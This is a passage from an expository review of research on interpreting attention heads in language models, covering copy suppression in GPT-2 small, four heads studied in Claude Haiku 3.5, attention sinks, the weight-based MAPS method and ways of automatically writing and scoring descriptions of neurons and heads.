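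The percentage also depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it makes it better, although it helps on average. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, where gains and losses cancel, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, regardless of direction. The filters that define the stripped-down head also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, as it should, but a score of 50% on this test would be very little evidence that a head performs copy suppression.

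Copy suppression accounts for some of the self-repair in GPT-2 small. When researchers remove the heads that copy "Mary", the suppressing heads no longer have a strong prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues estimate that head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer produce 39% of the self-repair on Mary-and-John sentences.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

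Heads in a modern commercial model might be harder to describe than those in GPT-2 small. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that Anthropic built for examining heads over a large body of text, and uses it on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows which tokens a head attends to in the texts where it is most active. It can also explain an attention score in terms of features. The score for two positions is a product of their residual stream vectors with the QK circuit in between, so writing each vector as a sum of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features. The largest terms indicate which features the head was matching.

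In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break that followed "dream". Ordinary induction could not explain this, because "gleam" had not appeared earlier. The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head was matching on rhyme. Its OV circuit copied the attended token, here the line break, as any induction head's does. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The explanation of the rhyme is convincing, but it covers one example and doesn't establish how much of the head's activity involves rhyme.

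Earlier work at Anthropic on how the model decides where to break a line had already identified another head. At each line break, this head attends to the previous line break and helps compute the width of the line. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776". On general text, the head also attends from the second part of these years to the first, and does the same with long words such as "interpret" + "ability". Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot, and few of the texts they examined showed the head doing anything else.

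This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, but the description of even one of its behaviours was wrong, although it fit all the examples. When the researchers put every year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested a cut-off. Luger and colleagues don't explain it, and the tokenizer splits 1987 in the same way as 1986.

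A third head helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. The texts on which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions, but they included other cases where the model was about to repeat something, such as the name of a speaker in a dialogue. This time the plots showed one continuous cloud. The feature pairs for different kinds of text shared only a loose pattern, in which a feature for "about to give this kind of content" matched a feature for "this is the relevant content".

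Luger and colleagues passed features through the head's key weights to decide whether this was one behaviour or many. Features for different kinds of relevant content point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. When they ran the same analysis on the line-width head's behaviour with years, they found only other features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general role, though they examined only a handful of examples. "Relevant content" is so broad that a counterexample would be hard to find, and they admit they lack a description precise enough to test.

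The last head attends between the names of places and people. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids linking things that belong together. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. If attention had nothing to do with the country, this would happen in about 20%.

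The head's weights are consistent with this. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head converts them to queries and keys, the average falls to −0.47, while the average between a country and cities elsewhere is close to zero.

The researchers' precise rule worked almost perfectly on their own sentences but much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's most active examples had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region. One puzzling case did fit the rule after further work. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written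 features about Zambia at the "a". Nobody could have seen this connection from the words alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does with places.

These four heads illustrate different difficulties but are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 have one role or several.

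### Attention sinks and an inventory of attention

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to something. It attends to a token whose value vector adds very little to the stream, usually the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Suppose 500 ordinary tokens each have a raw score of 0 and the first token has a score of 10. The softmax gives the first token about 98% of the attention, and the head writes almost nothing. If a token that the head matches then appears with a score of 15, that token gets more than 99% of the attention and the head becomes active.

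*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how common this is across all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The texts were 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received about 60% of attention overall and 84% in layer 2. Attention to sinks still serves a purpose. In the layers Oskin tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens harmed the model more than removing the head altogether, because the head now added irrelevant material to the stream.

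He then sorted the rest of the attention into twelve operations by where the attended token was and how it related to the current token. Attention to common function words and punctuation more than 64 tokens back fit none of the twelve. The table below groups his results.

| Where the attention goes, leaving out sinks | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
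| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

Induction accounts for a small share of attention, considering how much research it has attracted, but Oskin's results illustrate that a share of attention doesn't measure importance. He tried to predict the model's next token by copying whatever had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. When he used the attention of a small group of heads in the middle and later layers to select the occurrence, this improved a simple word-counting predictor by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for the best rule that ignored attention. Rules based on the heads that attend most to nearby tokens added little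 or nothing beyond what rules that ignored attention achieved.

Hardly any head specialised in one operation. For the median head, the most common operation received 23% of the attention outside sinks, and Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse. This result is not really comparable with Kissane and colleagues' conclusion that most heads have several roles, because Oskin's categories are mostly based on distance, and a head can follow one rule at many distances. In copy suppression, for example, the word to suppress might be 5 tokens back or 500, so a head like 10.7 would look diffuse in this inventory even if it did nothing else. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads became almost purely local.

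Oskin's definition of a sink includes every line break and the first 64 tokens of each passage, so his inventory would discard the attention that the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 uses to measure lines. He did not ablate any heads for the inventory, and novels contain little of the code, tables and web addresses that make up much of a model's training text. The 23% figure is a sound description of where attention goes in fiction, but it isn't enough to determine how many functions a head has.

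### The trouble with naming heads

Researchers have named dozens of types of attention head. Zheng and colleagues group them into four stages borrowed from accounts of human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the text, reasoning, and preparing the answer. They acknowledge that the stages overlap, that most of the evidence comes from simple tasks, and that researchers have rarely checked whether a type of head found in one model does the same thing in another.

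*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticizes such lists more harshly, saying that they resemble dictionaries and obscure how heads relate to one another. The heads described above partly support this criticism. Head 10.7 acquired two names before anyone studied it on general text. Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover because it lowered the score of the right name in Mary-and-John sentences. It also behaves as what Olsson and colleagues would call an anti-copying head, because it lowers the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. Copy suppression explains both behaviours. Conversely, the single name "induction head" covers heads 5.1 and 5.5, even though they respond to different matches. McDougall and colleagues use "negative head" for a head that lowers confidence in a particular word, but the survey by Zheng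 and colleagues uses it for a head that favours answering "no".

A head's name is still a handy way to refer to a behaviour demonstrated on a particular kind of text, but it is misleading if readers take it as a summary of everything the head does.

### Is a head the right unit to describe?

If most heads do several unrelated things, writing one summary for each may be a mistake. Kadem and Zheng point out that removing a polysemantic head disrupts several functions at once, which makes ablation results harder to interpret. They also think the problem gets worse in larger models. More encouragingly, Maka and colleagues suggest that heads that help with several translation problems may supply a piece of information that all the problems require.

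Luger and colleagues note that polysemantic heads are easier to untangle than polysemantic neurons. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers can separate its meanings only by combining it with other neurons. A head can write in many directions, so the line-width head could write widths in one direction and years in another, and later components could read each separately. If it does, three narrower heads should be able to replace it and together produce the same output. Luger and colleagues propose this replacement as a test, but nobody has yet run it on this head.

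A behaviour spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, would be harder to deal with. For example, four heads might each supply a quarter of some effect while mostly doing other things. An accurate summary of each head's main role would omit the shared effect, and removing any one head would barely change that effect. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens in real language models, but they know of no confirmed example. The heads that handle line breaks work as a group, but each can also be understood on its own.

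Features are the obvious alternative to heads, but they have the opposite weakness of splitting up a single behaviour. An SAE feature for an attention layer writes in only one direction, and copying needs a different direction for each word the head might copy, so the SAE has to use many features to represent it. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of the form "this particular word comes next by induction", including one just for "board". Luger and colleagues think such behaviours may make more sense as one unit. They hope for a method that would split the line-width head into three parts and leave the answer-selection head whole, but no existing method does this reliably.

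Until one does, heads are a reasonable place to start, because the model's architecture fixes the boundaries between them, while a list of features depends on how someone trained the SAE. But a useful summary of a head would have to list its separate behaviours and estimate how much of the head's effect each one explains. Of the heads discussed here, only head 10.7 has such an estimate.

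## Can a head's function be read from its weights?

A summary of a head based on text depends on which texts the researcher chose. A summary derived from the head's weights would avoid this problem, because the weights are the same whatever the text. The main method of this kind is MAPS, which Elhelo and Geva (2024) used in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* to estimate what the attention heads of six language models write. They needed text only to test the estimates.

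### From weights to a table of tokens

Suppose a head gives all its attention to the token "France", and the residual stream at that position still holds only the embedding of "France". Multiplying this vector by the head's OV circuit and then by the model's final matrix gives the amount the head adds to each token's logit, leaving aside the final normalisation. For an attended token s and a possible next token t, the amount is

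M(s, t) = eₛ W_VO uₜ

where eₛ is the embedding of s, W_VO is the OV circuit (transposed, because Elhelo and Geva write vectors as rows) and uₜ is the column of the final matrix that belongs to t. Stacking all the embeddings into a matrix E and all the columns into a matrix U gives every pair of tokens at once:

M = E W_VO U

The row for "France" lists how much the head raises or lowers the score of each possible next token when it attends to "France". If the head supplies capitals, "Paris" should have one of the highest values in that row. If the head copies, each row's highest value should be for the attended token itself.

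Elhage and colleagues used the same table for their one-layer model, where it is exact. In a deeper model it is an approximation, because earlier layers have already changed the vector that the head reads. Elhelo and Geva partly corrected for this by passing each embedding through the first MLP layer before multiplying. They skipped this step for heads in the first layer, which come before that MLP, and for all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, where it made the results worse.

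### Two ways to search the table

M is too large to read in full, so one way to study it is to decide in advance what to look for. Elhelo and Geva compiled lists of token pairs for 20 relations, including country to capital, adjective to comparative, word to first letter and English to Spanish. A head's relation score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t's entry is among the k highest in the row for s. For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word.

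If a head's top ten tokens include the right capital for 5 out of 20 countries, the head scores 25%. Elhelo and Geva class a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%, so this head passes. Ten tokens drawn at random from 50,000 would include the right capital once in 5,000 tries, so 5 out of 20 is far more than chance would produce. But "implements" is a strong word for a head that misses 15 of the 20 countries. In Pythia 12B, the same label covers heads that just reach 15% and one that scores 97%.

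To check the threshold, Elhelo and Geva applied it to random matrices with the same average and spread as each layer's real ones. No random matrix passed for any relation in five of the models, and 5 passed in GPT-2 xl, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. This rules out chance, but some heads might pass because they copy. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a head that roughly copies whatever it attends to might also raise the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". In GPT-2 medium, many heads known to copy names also passed for country to capital. Elhelo and Geva take this to mean that the heads have several functions, which may be right. The comparison with random matrices can't settle which explanation is correct, because random matrices don't copy.

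The relation score can find only what someone thought to look for. The other solution is to find the tokens on which the head acts most strongly, using a saliency score:

σₜ = ‖eₜ W_VO‖ / ‖eₜ‖

If the embedding of "month" has length 2 and the head turns it into a vector of length 3, the score is 3/2, or 1.5. Researchers can then read the rows of M for the highest-scoring tokens. Picking the largest entries in M instead would favour tokens with long embeddings, and the entries might all come from a few rows.

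### Do the scores match what heads do?

Elhelo and Geva first compared the relation scores with the heads' outputs on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". They projected each head's output at the last token into the vocabulary and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. This gave each head a second score for each relation, which they correlated with the score from its weights.

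Forcing each head in Llama-3.1 8B to attend only to the last token gave correlations between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations. This leaves the QK circuit out of the test, so the result mainly shows that an embedding is a fair substitute for the vector a head actually reads. With normal attention, the correlation for country to capital stayed at 0.85, but the one for word to last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Correlations were weak either way for product to company (0.46 and 0.49) and for worker to workplace, such as "farmer" to "farm" (0.44 and 0.45). No head scored above 18% on the first of these relations or 10% on the second, so there was little to correlate. Only five heads pass the threshold for country to capital, so its correlation of 0.85 probably reflects agreement about a small number of heads.

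Elhelo and Geva ran a more demanding test by removing heads to see whether the model could still do the task. They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt, and compared the result with removing the same number of other heads at random. They also measured accuracy on control tasks, which involve other relations. In Pythia 12B, the model used for their main results, accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00 after they removed the highest-scoring heads, but only to 0.95 after they removed random ones. The table also includes cases with less clear-cut results.

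| Model | Relation | Intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Word to first letter | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.96, 0.67 |
| GPT-2 xl | Object to category | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
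| Llama-3.1 70B | Copying | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.97, 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Noun to pronoun | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

The relation scores clearly pick out heads that matter, since removing random heads almost never did comparable damage. It is less certain that those heads matter only for the relation in question. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads for the object-to-category relation (such as "tiger" to "animal") hurt the control task nearly as much as the target task, even though Elhelo and Geva had chosen control relations that shared few heads with the target. They reported no control task for four of the ten relations in Pythia 6.9B.

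The number of heads removed is also large. The result for capitals in Pythia 12B required removing 75 heads, but only 31 heads in that model pass the 15% threshold for the relation, so more than half of the removed heads don't count as country-to-capital heads by the method's standard. But in Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads had no effect on the noun-to-pronoun task. Either other components compensated for the loss or the model never depended on those heads for the task.

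### Descriptions for 2,224 heads

Elhelo and Geva also automated the search for functions nobody had specified. For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens with the highest saliency scores and listed the top five entries in each token's row. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any clear pattern in the list or answer that there was none.

One list, for head 16.11 of Pythia 6.9B, contained pairs such as "week" and "months", "month" and "year", and "years" and "decades". GPT-4o described the pattern as extending periods of time to longer ones. A head in GPT-2 xl connected terms from science fiction and fantasy, such as "Jedi" and "lightsaber".

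GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the heads, with rates of 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers but only 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads, and in 80% of cases they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of all the heads checked, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the student couldn't see. If the sample is typical, the share of heads where a person would also see a pattern is closer to half than to 62%. GPT-4o rarely missed a pattern when there was one, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions as poor.

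The students judged the descriptions against the lists of tokens, not against the model's behaviour on text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) therefore class the check as one of plausibility in their survey of such methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. A description can summarise 30 rows perfectly and still poorly predict what the head does in a news article.

Even if every description were right, describing 62% of heads would not explain 62% of the model's behaviour. Each description is based on 150 of the table's 2.5 billion entries, and the head may do something different with the other 50,000 or so tokens. When Elhelo and Geva examined heads that earlier studies had named, they found additional functions in all of them. The count also gives every head equal weight and leaves out the MLP layers. Most importantly, it doesn't account for how often a head attends to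 the tokens in its description. If head 16.11 mostly attends to the first token of the text, what it does with weeks and months will rarely affect a prediction.

### What the table leaves out

M comes from the OV circuit alone, so it shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, not whether it will attend there. For example, head 8.11 of GPT-2 small scores 88% for copying names when judged from its weights. On prompts of the form "This is a document about" followed by a name, it promoted the name only 23% of the time. When the prompt listed names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again, it did so 92% of the time. The head can copy names, as its weights indicate, but whether it does depends on the prompt. Because M leaves out where a head attends, MAPS could not have found the difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, the two induction heads that copy in much the same way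 but respond to matches of different lengths.

The relations also have to consist of pairs of single tokens. Elhelo and Geva expect the method to miss operations that involve idioms or a token's position. Names that split into several tokens were less of a problem. When Elhelo and Geva repeated the correlation test with such names for 11 relations in three models, the correlation was at most 0.05 lower than for single tokens in 53 of 64 comparisons.

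Context is harder to deal with because M has only one row for each token. "Apple" starts from the same embedding in a recipe and a financial report, but by the middle of the network the model may represent the two uses quite differently. Projection into the vocabulary also assumes that a head's output affects the next token directly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, identifies the technique's main limitation as the assumption that intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. This assumption often fails for early heads. A previous-token head writes information for an induction head to use, so its row for "cat" could look like nonsense even if the head works perfectly. This is a likely reason MAPS finds so few patterns in early layers.

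### Reading more of the weights

Work in 2026 has tried to recover some of what MAPS leaves out. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for heads that write for other heads. A head in GPT-2 small can write in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head forms its queries, keys or values from only 64. The researchers measured how far two such subspaces overlap:

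overlap = Σᵢ cos² θᵢ

Here the θᵢ are the 64 angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. The overlap is 64 if the subspaces are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular, and about 5 on average if they are random.

Some of the highest overlaps were between the outputs of previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads, as the account of induction predicts. Others matched connections that Wang and colleagues had found by running Mary-and-John sentences through the model. But the strongest links through the value matrices were hard to interpret, and two heads in layer 4 overlapped strongly with the keys of many later heads. An overlap means that one head can read what another writes, but whether it does so depends on the text.

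Another approach divides each head into smaller parts. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes along another. These directions are called singular vectors, and each piece's strength is called its singular value. *Beyond Components* (2025) applied this to both circuits of each head and isolated directions related to gender and number in a head's output. But it isn't obvious why directions defined by matrix algebra should mean anything to a person. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found that singular vectors line up with features in a model where the features are directly observable, and proved that one should expect this under a range of conditions. Their evidence for real language models is indirect, because nobody can observe the features in those models directly.

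*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses singular vectors to describe where a head attends as well as what it writes. The researchers automatically labelled the three strongest directions on each side of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. One head in layer 11 has a pair of query and key directions for festivals and seasonal events, and the head attended from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". Setting that pair's singular value to zero disrupted this attention. Another pair in the same head concerns places of origin, so a single label for the head would have been misleading. Unlike MAPS, the method needs text to produce the labels. The researchers warn that automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions, and many of the directions they labelled received a score of zero.

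All of these methods examine one head at a time or compare heads in pairs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into pieces without separating them by head. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. Unlike singular vectors, the pieces can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix, and training selects them by their effect on the output. Training aims for pieces of which only a few are needed on any input, while the rest can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. To enforce this, it searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most.

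In the attention layers, the resulting pieces typically spanned several heads. For example, one piece of a query matrix and one of a key matrix together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Luger and colleagues suspected this kind of shared behaviour but could not confirm it in a real language model. If it is common in larger models, a method like MAPS will measure only a fraction of such a behaviour in each head, which may be too small to pass any threshold. But the decomposition needs training on text, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a model the size of Llama-3.1 70B, which has about a thousand times as many parameters.

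## Can head summaries be written and checked automatically?

Kissane and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small required a person to read the texts behind ten features for each of 144 heads. Larger models have thousands of heads and far more neurons, so researchers have tried to give this reading to a language model. They usually run a large body of text through the model under study and collect the passages on which a component is most active. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description. The researchers then test the description on passages that played no part in writing it. (MAPS also uses a language model to write descriptions, but from a head's weights.)

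### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers automated descriptions of neurons first, because a neuron has a single activation at each token, which they can use to rank passages. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explain the design. GPT-4 described each neuron after reading the 20 passages, out of 50,000, with the highest activations. It then predicted the neuron's activation at every token of a passage from the description alone. This method, called simulation scoring, scores a description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

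For example, suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. Predicting 0, 0, 10 and 0 puts the peak on the right token and scores 0.97, while predicting 10, 0, 0 and 0 scores −0.44.

OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores were lower for deeper layers and for larger models. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people, though it improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's response to them.

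Part of the problem was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bills and colleagues therefore searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe, and these scored 0.718 on average. Some improvement was inevitable because the search adjusted each direction to raise its score.

Later in 2023, a different design dispensed with the simulator. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced SASC, short for "summarize and score", which works on anything that turns a text into a number. It ranks three-word phrases by the component's response, and GPT-3 proposes five descriptions from a sample of the top phrases. For each description, GPT-3 writes ten sentences that fit it and ten that don't. The score is

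score = (average response to fitting sentences − average response to the others) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the component's responses to ordinary text. SASC keeps the description with the highest score.

The researchers tested SASC on 54 artificial components, each built to respond to a known theme such as sports. It recovered 88% of the themes, and 75% without the scoring step. When the phrases came from a randomly chosen dataset instead of one about the theme, it recovered 67%. The 67% figure probably better reflects real use, where nobody knows in advance which texts will be relevant.

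SASC's descriptions of features from BERT scored higher than human ones 61% of the time, averaging 1.6 standard deviations compared with 1.0 for the human descriptions. The comparison favours SASC because it had picked the best of five descriptions using the same score used in the comparison.

### Why the top examples mislead

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Precision, the share of passages fitting the description that activate the component, is low when the description is too broad. Recall, the share of activating passages that fit the description, is low when it is too narrow.

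Suppose a component is active on 100 passages out of 10,000.

| | Fits the description | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passages that activate the component | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 passages that don't | 900 | 9,000 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 90/990, or about 9%. If someone used this description to predict when the component is active, ten out of eleven predictions of activity would be wrong. A researcher who looked only at the activating passages would miss these errors, because the description fits nine in ten of those passages.

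Adding a few inactive passages to the test barely helps. If the test used all 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, the description would fit about 9 of the inactive ones, and its precision would appear to be 91%. Bills and colleagues computed their scores from just five top passages and five random ones. With this description, there is a 62% chance, or (10/11)⁵, that five random inactive passages would include no false alarm.

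Rarer errors are even harder to catch. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", a test using five random passages will reveal the mistake only about once in 200 tries.

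To find out how much this matters in practice, Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, and checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched ordinary text for words the neuron responded to, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the description. Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. One neuron, described as responding to colour words, responded to "violet" but not to "magenta".

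The result is discouraging because these descriptions were among the best-scoring 0.6%. The audit's measure of recall was a little strict, since it counted any activation above zero while GPT-4 had been shown only the strongest ones, but this doesn't explain the low precision. Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher original scores were not more accurate in the audit.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron described as responding to years carries the year, giving it the activation it has on a different year should change the answer accordingly. They found little or no such effect, so a description of what activates a neuron is a poor guide to what the neuron does. The descriptions can still be right about when the neurons respond, since a year may be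 spread over many neurons. OpenAI's summary mentions a similar gap, in that a neuron that activates on full stops might help capitalise the next word or count sentences.

The choice of text can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron can show different patterns on different datasets, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) discusses. A researcher who used only one dataset would have no reason to doubt the pattern found there.

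Later tests draw on a wider range of examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing descriptions that hold for more than the strongest activations. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, describes a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens should activate the feature. The activating passages come from across the range of activation strengths, but the inactive ones have tokens highlighted at random. Random tokens will rarely resemble the feature's real triggers, so a description that is slightly too broad could still score well.

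Any test that uses a language model to apply the description has another weakness. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description.

### Describing a head through the neurons it activates

A head is harder to describe than a neuron because it relates two positions and has no single activation for ranking passages. On a passage of 100 tokens, a head has 5,050 attention weights, because each token attends to itself and every earlier token. At each position the head also writes a vector, which can affect later components in many ways.

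Neo and colleagues avoided this by measuring only one effect of the head, which is how much it activates "next-token neurons". These are neurons in the last layers whose output strongly promotes a particular token. For each neuron, the effect is a single number, the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights.

Neo and colleagues ran 10,000 passages through GPT-2 Large and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They cut text from the start of each passage for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its activation. They counted a head as active on a passage if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the average head's. For each head that was active on between a quarter and three-quarters of the passages, they asked GPT-4 what distinguished the passages where the head was active from the rest.

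One head activated the "as" neuron after "will be available as early" and "would reach as high", but not after "other kinds of work, such" or "whatever he wants so long". GPT-4 described the active cases as phrases giving an approximate time, a range or a comparison. Of two heads that shared a neuron for "number", one was active in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and the other in phrases such as "passport number".

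To test a description, GPT-4 used it to sort ten new passages into active and inactive. Neo and colleagues describe their score as the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but their formula is

score = ½ × [TP / (TP + FP) + TN / (TN + FN)]

where TP and FP are the correct and incorrect predictions that the head is active, and TN and FN are the correct and incorrect predictions that it is inactive. This averages how often each kind of prediction is right, so guessing scores about 0.5. The average for GPT-2 Large was 0.575. The difference from chance was statistically significant, but most descriptions evidently predicted little, and the good examples are not typical.

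Zeroing a head lowered the token's probability more on passages where the head was active than on other passages, which supports the claim that the head helps predict the token. The effect was small, possibly because other heads also helped predict the token or compensated for the loss.

GPT-4 failed in particular on heads that were active only when a passage repeated an earlier phrase, as induction heads are. Each passage repeated a different phrase, so the active passages had no words in common, and GPT-4 offered descriptions such as "a more complex context or multiple ideas". This is a serious weakness for describing heads, because a head's rule often depends on how two tokens relate rather than which tokens they are.

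The method also covers very little of what a head does. Every passage, active or inactive, comes from the top 20 for one neuron. The description for the "as" head therefore covers when the head helps predict "as", given that the neuron is strongly active, but not how the head affects other tokens or neurons.

### From sentences to rules

Huang and colleagues doubted that ordinary language was precise enough for these descriptions. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether 2000 and 2003 count. They suggested that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

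Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, replaced sentences with lists of rules. They trained a separate SAE on the output of every head in GPT-2 small, which gave each head 2,048 output features, and described when each of these becomes active. The rules refer to input features, which come from another SAE trained on the residual stream. There are three types:

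- A skip-gram rule has the form "k ... q → feature". The output feature becomes active when the current token has input feature q and an earlier token has input feature k.
- An absence rule describes an earlier token that prevents this.
- A counting rule depends on how often something has occurred.

The researchers extract skip-gram rules from the head's weights using two scores:

value score of k = u · (V dₖ)

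attention score of q and k = (Q d_q) · (K dₖ)

Here dₖ and d_q are the directions of the two input features, and u is the direction that detects the output feature. A high value score means that attending to a token with k activates the output feature. A high attention score means that a token with q attends strongly to a token with k. If both scores are high, the pair is a candidate rule.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and pair each with the 100 features that have the highest attention scores for it. They then rank these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by giving each pair an adjustable weight and using gradients, much as Michel and colleagues did for whole heads. The gradient ranking needs some text, but it found more of the activating passages with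 fewer rules, though precision was somewhat lower.

Three features of head 0.0 show how rules compare with sentences. The sentences in the table are the kind someone might write after reading the top examples.

| Feature | A sentence | Some of the highest-scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | "Then" in a sentence that began with "If" | If ... then; If ... Then; If ... you |
| 1476 | Text about cars and driving | vehicle ... sober; vehicle ... cruise; truck ... seat |
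| 429 | The end of a web address | :// ... com, unless "twitter" appears |

The first sentence is nearly as good as the rules and much easier to remember, although it misses "If ... you". The sentence for the second feature is vaguer, because it suggests activity throughout an article about cars, while the rules require particular words to follow one another. A single summary for the whole head would have to cover conditional sentences, driving and web addresses, so it would almost certainly be vague.

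The top examples for the third feature don't show that "twitter" can keep it inactive. The feature is active at the end of "http://video.cnbc.com" but not at the end of "http://twitter.com". The token "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), so "twitter" takes attention away from "://". The value score of "twitter" is about zero, so the feature stays inactive. Someone who read only activating passages would have no reason to notice that "twitter" was missing from the web addresses.

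Such distractors seem to be common. Friedman and colleagues found one for the majority of features, though their paper gives the share in the first layer as over a fourth in one place and over a third in another. When they added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a passage, average activation fell as the number of copies rose. They found only a few counting rules. For instance, one feature of head 0.10 tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times.

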